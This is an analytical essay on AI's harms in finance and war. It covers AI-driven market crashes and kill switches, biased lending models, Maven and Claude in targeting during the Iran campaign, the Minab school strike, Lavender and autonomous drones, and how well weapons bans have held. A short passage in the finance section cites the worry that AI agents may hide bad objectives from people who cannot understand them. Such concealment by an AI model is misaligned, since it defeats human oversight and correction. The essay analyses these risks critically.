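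Regulators have begun to prepare. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, has drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, including testing and incident management. The Bank of England is using simulated markets to study AI portfolio managers in Project Logos, a collaboration with the Bank for International Settlements. It is also studying whether AI agents herd and whether an emergency "kill switch" could limit the damage, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. The FCA's *The Mills Review* accepts that risk moves from single firms to the whole system as AI begins to act, but advises against rushing to write rules. In the Cambridge survey, 48% of the 130 authorities were still exploring AI for their own work or weren't engaged with it at all.

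A kill switch is useful only if people can take over the work after pressing it. Burges Salmon describes a risk of "collective forgetting", in which staff lose the skills to step in during a crisis. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, therefore wants separate markets that keep a human fallback. He argues that agents may learn how people think while people can't understand the agents, which would make prices harder to interpret and hide bad objectives. This may be too pessimistic about LLMs, whose written reasoning in the fund-run experiment at least helped researchers see why the models disagreed. But a human fallback would be valuable either way, and keeping one is much easier than rebuilding it after the experienced traders have retired.

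### How a lending model can discriminate

Lending affects far more people directly than trading does, and lenders have used statistical models for decades. A model can disadvantage a group even if it has no data on who belongs to it. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, Blue and Green, apply for loans. The south has 800 of the Blues and 200 of the Greens, and the north has the rest. If the lender sees that southerners default more often and lends only to northerners, it will approve 80% of Greens and 20% of Blues. A reliable Blue borrower in the south will be refused because other southerners default more often.

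Deleting the postcode may not solve the problem, because income, employer and shopping habits can together reveal much the same information. A model may also be less accurate for people with short credit histories. Suppose a lender requires a 92% chance of repayment, the average applicant has an 88% chance, and two applicants each have a 96% chance. For the first, who has a long credit record, the model gives the record a weight of 90% and the average 10%, and estimates a 95.2% chance. For the second, who has a short record, it gives the record 40% and the average 60%, and estimates 91.2%, so the lender refuses the loan. If one group tends to have shorter records, the lender will refuse more of that group's good borrowers.

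*How Costly Is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) found that credit scores were less accurate for minority and low-income applicants for American mortgages, and estimated that making the scores equally accurate would remove about half the gap in approvals. More or better data could therefore help, but hiding race from the model wouldn't.

A more sophisticated model isn't necessarily fairer. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared an older statistical method with machine learning on millions of American mortgages. Machine learning predicted defaults better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to benefit from the change. In a simulated market, switching to machine learning slightly narrowed the gap between groups in who got a loan but widened the gap in interest rates. Most of the effect came from the new model fitting complicated patterns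 of risk, rather than from inferring borrowers' race.

Profit can produce a different kind of unfairness. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) examined American mortgages on which the lender was protected against default. Black and Latino borrowers still paid higher rates than others with equivalent risk, at a total cost of more than $450 million a year. One possible reason is that lenders charge more where customers have fewer alternatives or are less likely to shop around. That information can help a model maximise profit even though it does not help predict default.

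An early version of the study became well known for finding that online lenders with automated systems discriminated 40% less than lenders who met customers face to face. But in the published version, the online lenders' racial gaps were similar to other lenders' on one main type of mortgage and smaller on another.

LLMs can discriminate more directly. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested models on real loan applications, changing only the applicant's stated race and credit score. Black applicants needed a score about 120 points higher than otherwise identical white applicants to get the same approval rate, and about 30 points higher to get the same interest rate. Telling the model to avoid bias almost eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. American lenders can't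 legally use race this way, and the models are now old, so the result is better read as a warning about careless use than as an estimate of discrimination in real lending. It is still worrying that such a large bias could go unnoticed until someone tested for it.

### When algorithms reduce bias

The alternative to a biased model is often a biased person. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) examines emergency loans to American businesses during the pandemic. The government guaranteed the loans, so lenders had little reason to refuse an eligible firm as too risky. After banks automated their processing, they lent more to Black-owned businesses. Black-owned businesses relied most on automated lenders in places with more racial hostility, which suggests that automation helped partly by removing human prejudice.

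*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) found that staff at a high-cost British lender were too reluctant to lend to immigrants and older people, judged by the long-term profit those customers would have brought. But the firm assessed its staff on a short-term measure, and by that measure they showed no bias. The researchers calculated that an algorithm trained on long-term profit would have removed the bias and earned the firm more money.

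In this case, people were pursuing the narrow objective, and a better measure of profit led to fairer decisions. This counts against the idea that profit-seeking AI always treats people worse than the humans it replaces. But a customer who keeps paying late fees may be profitable in the long term too, so a better measure of profit might not protect them.

Outsiders can also check a model more easily than a loan officer's instincts, if they can get the data. In 2019 several customers complained that Apple's credit card, issued by Goldman Sachs, gave women lower limits than their husbands. New York's financial regulator examined the records of nearly 400,000 applicants and found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised the lack of transparency.

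Such checks depend on the law and on a regulator willing to enforce it. American regulators have traditionally treated a lending rule as potentially illegal if it harms a protected group without a good business reason, even if nobody intended to discriminate. This principle, known as disparate impact, is particularly important for models that don't use race as an input. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing it a lower priority.

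## AI already used in war

Armies rarely let AI choose and attack a target by itself. More often, the software sorts intelligence and recommends targets, and an officer decides whether to strike, which makes the officer the main safeguard. Most of the simulated crises left officers out, but recent wars offer some evidence of how well this safeguard works.

### From sensor data to a strike

The best-known targeting system is Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. Maven picks out objects in images and video and points analysts to unusual activity, as described in *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress. Palantir's current version, the Maven Smart System, also combines data from many sources, identifies the most important targets and helps choose the weapons, as Klare (2026) explains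 in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

Suppose a drone films a lorry beside a warehouse. An image model labels the lorry a missile launcher and gives the label a confidence score of 87%. The system then looks for other information about the same place, such as radio signals, satellite pictures and an entry in a database of enemy bases. If these are consistent, it adds the lorry to a list of possible targets. It ranks the list by the commander's priorities, so a launcher that could fire today comes above an empty barracks.

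An LLM can also write up the case for a strike. Air Force Times reports that Claude, running inside Maven, ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each. Analysts should then check that a lorry identified as a launcher really is one, and lawyers should weigh the military gain against the likely harm to civilians. A commander approves or rejects the strike. Afterwards, new images show whether the weapon hit.

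Mistakes early in this process are hard to catch later. The 87% refers only to the lorry's appearance and doesn't reflect whether the warehouse has become a clinic. If the database entry is ten years old, the target can be wrong even when the coordinates are exact. An officer who checks the list against the same database won't catch this error, because the two will agree.

### Automation bias and haste

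Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Even a diligent officer can show it. If the software has been right 99 times, carefully checking the hundredth target seems a poor use of time, especially when other targets are waiting.

Rushing the people who review targets can do a lot of damage even if the software stays equally accurate. If 50 of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong, reviewers who catch 40 of the mistakes would let 10 through. If they are rushed and catch only 10, they would let 40 through.

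In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both airmen. The Patriot's software followed fixed rules and was not modern AI, but the crew was in much the same position as an officer who has a long list to get through in little time.

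Over-reliance on AI varies between people. In an experiment published by Horowitz and Kahn in 2024, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with help from a person or an AI. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to over-rely on it. Those who knew nothing about it were slightly wary, and those who knew a lot were better at judging when to trust it. Training might help, although the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake.

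LLMs could make the problem worse because they write so well. Kane and Chaudhry warn that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates may make operators too deferential. A legal justification drafted by an LLM poses a similar danger, because the lawyer starts with the argument for striking and has to think of the objections alone. Kane and Chaudhry also mention the opposite risk, that soldiers will ignore a system whose weaknesses nobody has mapped.

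### The Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry put the tempo at more than twice that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

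It is less clear how many of these targets the AI found. Air Force Times credits the software with hundreds of coordinates on the first day, while American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Armies also prepare target lists long before a war, so the AI may have moved some old targets up a list rather than discovered new ones. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) describes AI's role as synthesising intelligence, helping to prioritise targets and building strike packages, the combinations of aircraft and weapons for each attack.

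A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people can check targets at the same time. If 40 reviewers were on duty at all times, each target could have had almost an hour of one person's time. The book *Project Maven* says the system has since reached 5,000 targets a day, which would leave the same reviewers less than 12 minutes for each. Outsiders can't tell whether the Iranian targets were seriously checked without knowing how many people checked them.

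The Pentagon's AI chief defended Maven before a House committee in May. Stanley (2026) said that its tools "amplify human judgment" and that the system had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting. He also said that the number of users had risen fourfold and daily AI data consumption eightfold. These figures show that officers found the system useful, but not that they chose better targets.

### The school in Minab

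On the first day of the campaign, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. About 260 pupils were there that Saturday morning, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*.

Estimates of the death toll differ. Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026), in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, reported at least 165 civilian deaths. Iranian state media, quoted by the American television station KEYT, said 168 children and 14 adults died. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators cited reports of at least 175 dead, including about 120 children. They wrote that, if those reports are right, this was the American military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

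Within two weeks, on 11 March, the New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, although President Trump had suggested that Iran could be to blame. American forces were attacking a neighbouring Iranian base that had once included the school building. Officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. A wall had separated the school from the base since at least 2016.

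Later reports suggest that people had several chances to prevent the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on two central failures. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the people preparing the strike missed the analyst's note, and the relevant computer systems didn't share information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three people told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

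None of this shows that AI chose the school. In their preliminary findings, investigators blamed old data and the officers who used it, and The Washington Post (2026) reported that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list. It is still unclear whether Maven or Claude ranked this target, and whether anyone looked at a recent picture of the building before the missile was launched. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, but in July the senators were still asking for the complete, unredacted report.

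AI might still have contributed through speed. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI didn't necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but moved it into operations faster and left fewer opportunities to verify it. This is plausible, because a staff with 1,000 targets to hit in a day has a strong reason to skip a second check. But commanders in a hurry skipped checks before AI too, so it would take evidence about this particular target to show that the software caused anyone to skip one.

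The same kind of mistake happened before targeting AI existed. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had misidentified the building as a Yugoslav military supply office, and the databases meant to prevent such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. One intelligence officer had doubts and tried to warn colleagues, but the strike went ahead.

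Better AI might have saved the children in Minab. Software is good at comparing thousands of old notes with new satellite pictures, and one search could have found the analyst's note. The Pentagon would first have had to connect its databases and request the search. A system set up only to produce more targets wouldn't have searched for evidence against one.

The naval buildings on the same block were a lawful target, as Just Security explains, so the legal dispute is about the school building and what the attackers should have known about it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) says that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The laws of war require those precautions whether or not a computer made the target list.

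### Lavender in Gaza

Israel's Lavender system reportedly picked out people, while Maven mainly identifies objects and places. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and its Hebrew-language partner *Local Call* published an investigation of it based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza.

According to the officers, Lavender learned from data on known militants and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Warning signs included changing phones or addresses often, or belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant. The army chose a cut-off score, and a lower cut-off produced a longer list. At its peak, the list had about 37,000 names.

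War could make such a system less reliable. Frequent changes of address may be suspicious in peacetime, but they become normal when hundreds of thousands of people flee their homes. The officers said Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, rescue workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name.

The reported error rate of about 10% comes from the same officers. They said intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that roughly nine in ten were militants. The army then allowed much wider use of the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly confirming that it was a man, and was little more than "a stamp of approval". If the sample was typical, 37,000 names would include about 3,700 mistakes. The army didn't attack everyone on the list, so this isn't a count of people killed by mistake.

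The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could lawfully attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. But the *Guardian* soon found a 2023 recording in which an Israeli intelligence colonel described using machine learning to find people who resembled known militants. He also said that people made the final decisions. So some such tool seems to have existed, but only the officers' accounts support the claims about the 20-second checks and the 10% figure.

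The civilian deaths the army reportedly allowed may be worse than the error rate. Two of the officers said that, early in the war, strikes were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Many of the strikes hit family homes at night. A perfectly accurate list would not have prevented those deaths, because people had set the limit. The software reportedly supplied enough names to apply that limit thousands of times. The army has denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

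### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming has been the main reason to give drones more autonomy. A pilot steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera, and if the enemy jams the radio link, the drone is usually lost. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works. Software then tracks the target from frame to frame and steers the drone for the last part of the flight.

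Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army that needed five to ten drones for each hit would then need only one or two. Results vary, though, and some American autonomous drones did badly in Ukraine. The Ukrainian and Russian armies also steer drones through long fibre-optic cables, which nobody can jam, so AI isn't the only way to deal with jamming.

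Terminal guidance leaves the choice of target to a person, but in 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian drone, the V2U, as able to search for and select targets by itself. An analyst told Good Morning America (2026) in May that Russia had used lethal autonomous weapons on the battlefield. The analyst thought Russia was willing to introduce AI faster than the United States because it cared much less about the risk to civilians. Hendrycks and colleagues fear this competitive pressure, although the analyst thought the United States still had the better military AI.

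Human pilots have not protected civilians reliably either, even without automation bias. UN monitors found that short-range drones caused more civilian casualties in Ukraine in January 2025 than any other weapon, although their pilots could see on camera whom they were attacking. In May 2025 a UN commission concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians around the city of Kherson amounted to crimes against humanity.

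An autonomous drone might spare people whom a cruel pilot would hunt, or it might mistake a tractor for a tank. It would also let one cruel commander send out a hundred drones without needing a hundred willing pilots. The evidence from Ukraine so far is mainly about hit rates, which aren't enough to determine which of these effects is larger.

### What the Pentagon's own projects show

The GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI project, such as automatic target recognition or AI agents. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's six "responsible AI" tenets, which cover matters such as oversight and testing.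 Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

The first figure is less alarming than it looks, because careful developers find risks. The four teams that found no risks may be a bigger worry. Monitoring is very important for these systems because a target recogniser that works in the desert may fail in snow, and nobody will notice the failure without checking.

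The GAO cautions that its survey of ten projects can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so their teams might still add safeguards. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that seven respondents expected continuous monitoring and that all ten had taken at least one step on governance. The answers predate Hegseth's January 2026 order to speed up.

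The GAO found that the Pentagon division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April 2026. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and give the council a charter, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

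Seven more salaries would cost almost nothing in a $1 trillion budget, so the vacancies reflect priorities. They are better evidence for the first of the four claims, about incentives, than the size of any contract.

On 16 September, a month before the GAO report, witnesses told a House human rights body that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control. They argued that AI leaves less time to intervene even when a person formally makes the decision, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026) lists five witnesses, including staff of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, so the panel wasn't neutral.

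But the witnesses had identified a real gap in the rules. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, doesn't cover software that recommends targets, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*. It applies to a drone that selects its own targets, but not to a ranked list that an officer approves in ten seconds. By July, members of Congress had proposed several bills on military AI and civilian protection, and Just Security thought it increasingly likely that the annual defence bill would include some substantive measures.

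### The case for targeting AI

The strongest case for military AI is defensive. A missile flying just above the sea at 300 metres a second takes about 80 seconds to cover 25 kilometres. A crew that has to detect it, discuss it and aim by hand may be killed before it can fire. Navies have used automatic guns against such missiles for decades. Few civilians travel that fast and that low, so the guns are less likely to hit them by mistake. A similar system killed the Tornado's crew by mistake, but without automation many ships would have no defence against these missiles.

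The case for military autonomy weakens as the setting gets more complicated. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that the case is serious, because AI handles information at a speed and scale no human team can match. But it raises concerns about extending autonomous targeting from air defence to ground operations and cities, because nobody can reliably predict how these systems will behave outside the conditions they were trained on.

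Targeting software saves labour. Researchers at Georgetown University reported in 2024 that, in exercises, an American Army unit using Maven needed about 20 people to do targeting work that had occupied roughly 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. An army could use the time saved to check each target more carefully, but the Iran campaign suggests that commanders prefer to use it to attack more targets.

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the same unit correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and less than 30% in snow. Image models have improved since then, so these figures are probably out of date, but they still illustrate the risk that an army will adopt a system for its speed before the system is as accurate as the people it assists.

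Software doesn't get tired, frightened or angry. An analyst in the tenth hour of a shift may miss a child on a screen, and a soldier whose friend has just died may not want to look for one. AI could also warn that a target is near a school or suggest a smaller weapon. These are good reasons to think it could save civilian lives, but there is very little public evidence that it has. Precise weapons can also kill civilians when officers choose the wrong target, and in Minab the missile apparently hit the place they had aimed at.

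### The missing comparison

To say that AI caused a death, we need to know what would have happened without it. Several of the lending studies could estimate this by comparing a bank's lending model with its old loan officers. The same comparison is hard to make for war because no one can fight a war again without the AI, and armies keep most of the relevant records secret.

Even a good estimate of the error rate wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose officers working by hand can prepare 300 targets a day and get 2% of them wrong, while officers with AI can prepare 1,000 and get 1% wrong. Working at full capacity, the officers with AI would have half the error rate but would get 10 targets wrong a day instead of 6.

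| | Targets struck | Share wrong | Wrong targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, one day | 300 | 2% | 6 |
| With AI, one day | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| By hand, until all 1,000 are struck | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |

With AI, each strike is half as likely to be a mistake, but the first day has four more mistakes because there are more strikes. Whether the AI has led to more deaths depends on what the commanders would have done without it. It has halved the number of mistakes if they would have struck the same 1,000 targets over several days, but added four if a ceasefire would have come after the first 300. A faster campaign might also end a war sooner, or make leaders more willing to start one, and investigating a single strike would not reveal either effect.

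Because of this uncertainty, critics can't show that AI has made these wars deadlier for civilians, nor can the Pentagon show that it has made them safer. So supporters of the dystopian scenario can't count every death in an AI-assisted campaign as evidence for the third claim, about large-scale harm.

Armies could find out much more without waiting for another war. They could ask two groups of officers, one with the software and one without, to assess old targets whose true nature is now known, including some schools and clinics. Varying the time limit would show how much haste affects their judgments. In real operations, the system could record its recommendations, how long reviewers spent on each one and what they changed. If officers almost never reject a target, either the software is excellent or nobody is really checking, and an audit of a few hundred approved targets would show which.

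## Whether earlier war and finance technologies stayed narrow, and whether limits held

The fourth claim, that wide harm from AI would last, assumes that people won't later manage to turn AI to better uses or ban the worst ones. Nobody can test this on AI yet, but earlier technologies give some idea. Computers, the internet and satellite navigation all started as military projects, and civilians were using each of them freely within about 25 years. Attempts to ban weapons have been less successful, particularly when an army believed it needed the weapon.

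### Three military projects that opened up

The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate firing tables for artillery. The war had ended by the time ENIAC worked, and its first big job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. But computers didn't stay specialised for long, because a machine that can calculate the path of a shell can be set up to calculate a payroll. ENIAC's two main designers started a company and delivered a commercial computer to the Census Bureau in 1951. In the same year Lyons, a British chain of tea shops, began using its own computer to calculate the value of its baking.

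The military remained an important customer. In 1962 American defence and space agencies bought practically every integrated circuit that American firms made. By 1968 their share had fallen to about 37%, and the average price had dropped from about $50 to just over $2. Some military restrictions also survive, such as US export controls on powerful computers, including the best AI chips.

The Pentagon's research agency launched the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, in 1969 so that researchers could share computers. Access to the network was restricted more than its uses were, and within a few years most of its traffic was email. In 1983 the Pentagon moved its military sites to a separate network. The National Science Foundation then built a network for universities, kept most commercial traffic off it until the early 1990s, and left private companies to carry the traffic from 1995.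 The technical rules were public, so anyone could build compatible equipment. Armies still run their own closed networks. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 revealed how much civilian traffic American intelligence agencies were collecting.

Satellite navigation took a similar time to open up to civilians. The Pentagon launched the first GPS satellite in 1978. Five years later a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing 269 people, and President Reagan promised civilians free use of GPS when it was ready. But the military deliberately blurred the civilian signal, limiting its accuracy to about 100 metres. The US Coast Guard then set up radio stations that broadcast corrections to counteract the blurring. President Clinton ended the blurring in 2000. The US Space Force still runs the satellites, has an encrypted signal for military use and can jam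 the civilian one in a war zone.

In all three cases, civilian uses joined the military ones without replacing them. The satellites that guide delivery vans also guide bombs. This history counts against the idea that AI will stay narrow in use, but gives little reason to expect its military uses to fade. General-purpose AI models took the opposite route, since private investors paid for them and armies bought them later. A technology that outgrows one narrow purpose can also acquire another, as the internet did with advertising.

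### Three weapons bans

In 1995 states agreed to ban lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states now discuss autonomous weapons. The United States had been developing such lasers, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. More than 100 states have joined the protocol, including the United States, Russia and China, and no army is known to have blinded enemy troops with such a weapon in a war since. Armies gave up little by accepting the ban, because they already had guns and the protocol still lets them use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and dazzle people temporarily.

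The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has nearly 190 members. The Soviet Union helped sponsor it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. The convention has no inspectors. Governments spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Inspection is difficult because much of the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons.

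The campaign against landmines began in the CCW too, but the states that used mines most could block a ban there. *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (Global Rift, 2026) recounts how Canada's foreign minister invited governments to bypass the CCW and sign a finished treaty in Ottawa 14 months later. In December 1997, 122 countries did. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but Global Rift says that for years even the main holdouts largely avoided using the mines.

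Since Russia invaded Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the Mine Ban Treaty, the most exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty during the war, which the campaigners' annual report, Landmine Monitor (2025), describes as unlawful. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that military analysts thought Ukraine's decision could help slow the Russian advance.

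The mine ban treaty still has 162 members, four fewer than in late 2025, but the five that left are on or near Russia's border and had the most reason to lay mines. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about 84% of them civilians. In Syria the number rose by more than half as people went home after the fall of the Assad government. Mines keep killing after a war because nobody can switch them off remotely, whereas software is easier to withdraw if whoever controls it wants to.

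### What separated them

| | Blinding lasers | Biological weapons | Landmines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on members | None | No inspectors | Annual reports, plus monitoring by campaigners |
| Military usefulness | Low | Disputed | High for a country that fears invasion |
| Stigma | Strong | Very strong | Strong, but weaker since 2022 |
| Result | Largely held | Widely joined, secretly broken | Five members have left |

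Verification can't explain why the ban on blinding lasers held and the ban on biological weapons didn't, because neither has inspectors. Military usefulness is a better explanation. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, when it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, but Soviet leaders evidently thought their biological weapons were worth the risk of exposure. Poland and Finland supported the landmine ban until they expected to need mines.

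Stigma affected how states broke away. The Soviet Union hid its programme, whereas the five European states withdrew openly and legally. Stigma can therefore make a weapon rarer without making cheating easier to detect. Military usefulness is the most plausible explanation, but with only three treaties and three possible causes, many others would also fit.

If it is right, some limits on AI are much more promising than others. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons resembles the laser ban, because few leaders want to give up that decision. But Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, notes that the nuclear powers haven't agreed on what human control means or how to hold each other to it. Autonomous drones look more like landmines. They are cheap and help a weaker army hold off a stronger one, and jamming gives both sides a reason to want them.

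### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Most governments want some kind of international rules. On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for the CCW to "advance to negotiations" on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

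Support for a binding treaty is narrower than that vote suggests, because the resolution called only for "an instrument", which could be voluntary. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or only being open to negotiating one.

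The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. A Peruvian ambassador offered a slower compromise of 15 days in each of the next two years. The United States preferred voluntary guidelines and, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), suggested discussing them for five years. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Supporters of a treaty replied that nobody wrote those laws with automated targeting in mind.

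The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened on the last night. At about 2am on Saturday 21 November, it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30am, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold's newsletter belongs to an advocacy group that favours a treaty, but other reports agree on the outcome. A group of experts will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding.

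The Swiss government called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable, because governments now have an agreed timetable for writing something, but each can still veto the result. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes a campaigner who counts this as the 14th year of talks.

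The consensus rule is only part of the explanation. The CCW banned blinding lasers under the same rule, but the United States and Russia were willing to do without those. Supporters could now copy the landmine campaign and write a treaty outside the CCW. It would have plenty of members and might stigmatize the weapons, but it wouldn't bind the countries building the most advanced ones. It might also do little about armed groups. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even to make.

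### Can inspectors check software?

Some past treaties have worked because inspectors could check compliance by measurement. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Methods for working out what happens inside neural networks don't yet give results that all experts would accept.

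Software also changes too easily for one inspection to prove much. An inspector could confirm that 1,000 drones need a pilot's approval before they attack, and the next day their owner could remove that requirement with an update that doesn't change how the drones look. A state would need factories and months of work to convert 1,000 missiles, which satellites might notice. A government would also be reluctant to show its targeting code to a rival, who could use it to find weaknesses.

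The argument is strongest for small drones and weaker for large AI systems. Training a leading model takes huge data centres, which inspectors could find and visit. A treaty could also restrict what is visible from outside, such as how many drones an army has or how long they can fly. Tamper-proof records of each attack might help settle an accusation later, if both sides trusted the device that kept them.

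When governments can't verify each other's compliance, they can still tell each other about their tests and accidents. These confidence-building measures reduced some risks in the Cold War, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* suggests they may suit the present better than formal limits. But even a treaty with good inspections won't last if a government no longer wants it. The 1987 missile treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of breaking it, and the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026.

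### A financial rule that never took effect

Finance has a close parallel in a rule that the SEC proposed in July 2023 for software that predicts or steers investors' behaviour, which the SEC called predictive data analytics. For example, a trading app might earn money whenever a customer trades, and its model might learn that messages about volatile shares make people trade more. The firm would have had to check whether the model put the firm's interests ahead of the customer's and, if so, remove the conflict or neutralise its effect rather than just disclose it in the small print.

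This SEC proposal was an unusually direct attempt to stop companies from giving AI too narrow an objective. Critics called it badly drafted and pointed out that its definition of the technology was broad enough to cover a spreadsheet. Two of the five commissioners voted against it, and by 2024 the SEC was planning to revise it. In June 2025, under a chairman appointed by President Trump, the SEC withdrew it along with 13 other proposals.

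The SEC's withdrawal of its proposed 2023 rule is only modest evidence for the fourth claim, because nobody knows whether the rule would have worked and a future SEC could propose a better one. American brokers must still act in a customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, but a message that only encourages people to trade may not count as a recommendation. The rule would have cost firms money to prevent a harm that few customers had noticed. Circuit breakers have lasted much longer, probably because they followed crashes and protect the firms too.

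### How far to trust these comparisons

These cases are few and hand-picked. Computers, the internet and GPS are famous because they spread, while torpedoes, after more than 150 years, are still used to sink ships. Even three cases picked at random would prove little. If only 37% of military technologies ever opened up to civilians, all three would still have done so about 5% of the time (0.37³). The treaties are also a deliberately mixed selection, so they don't show how often bans succeed.

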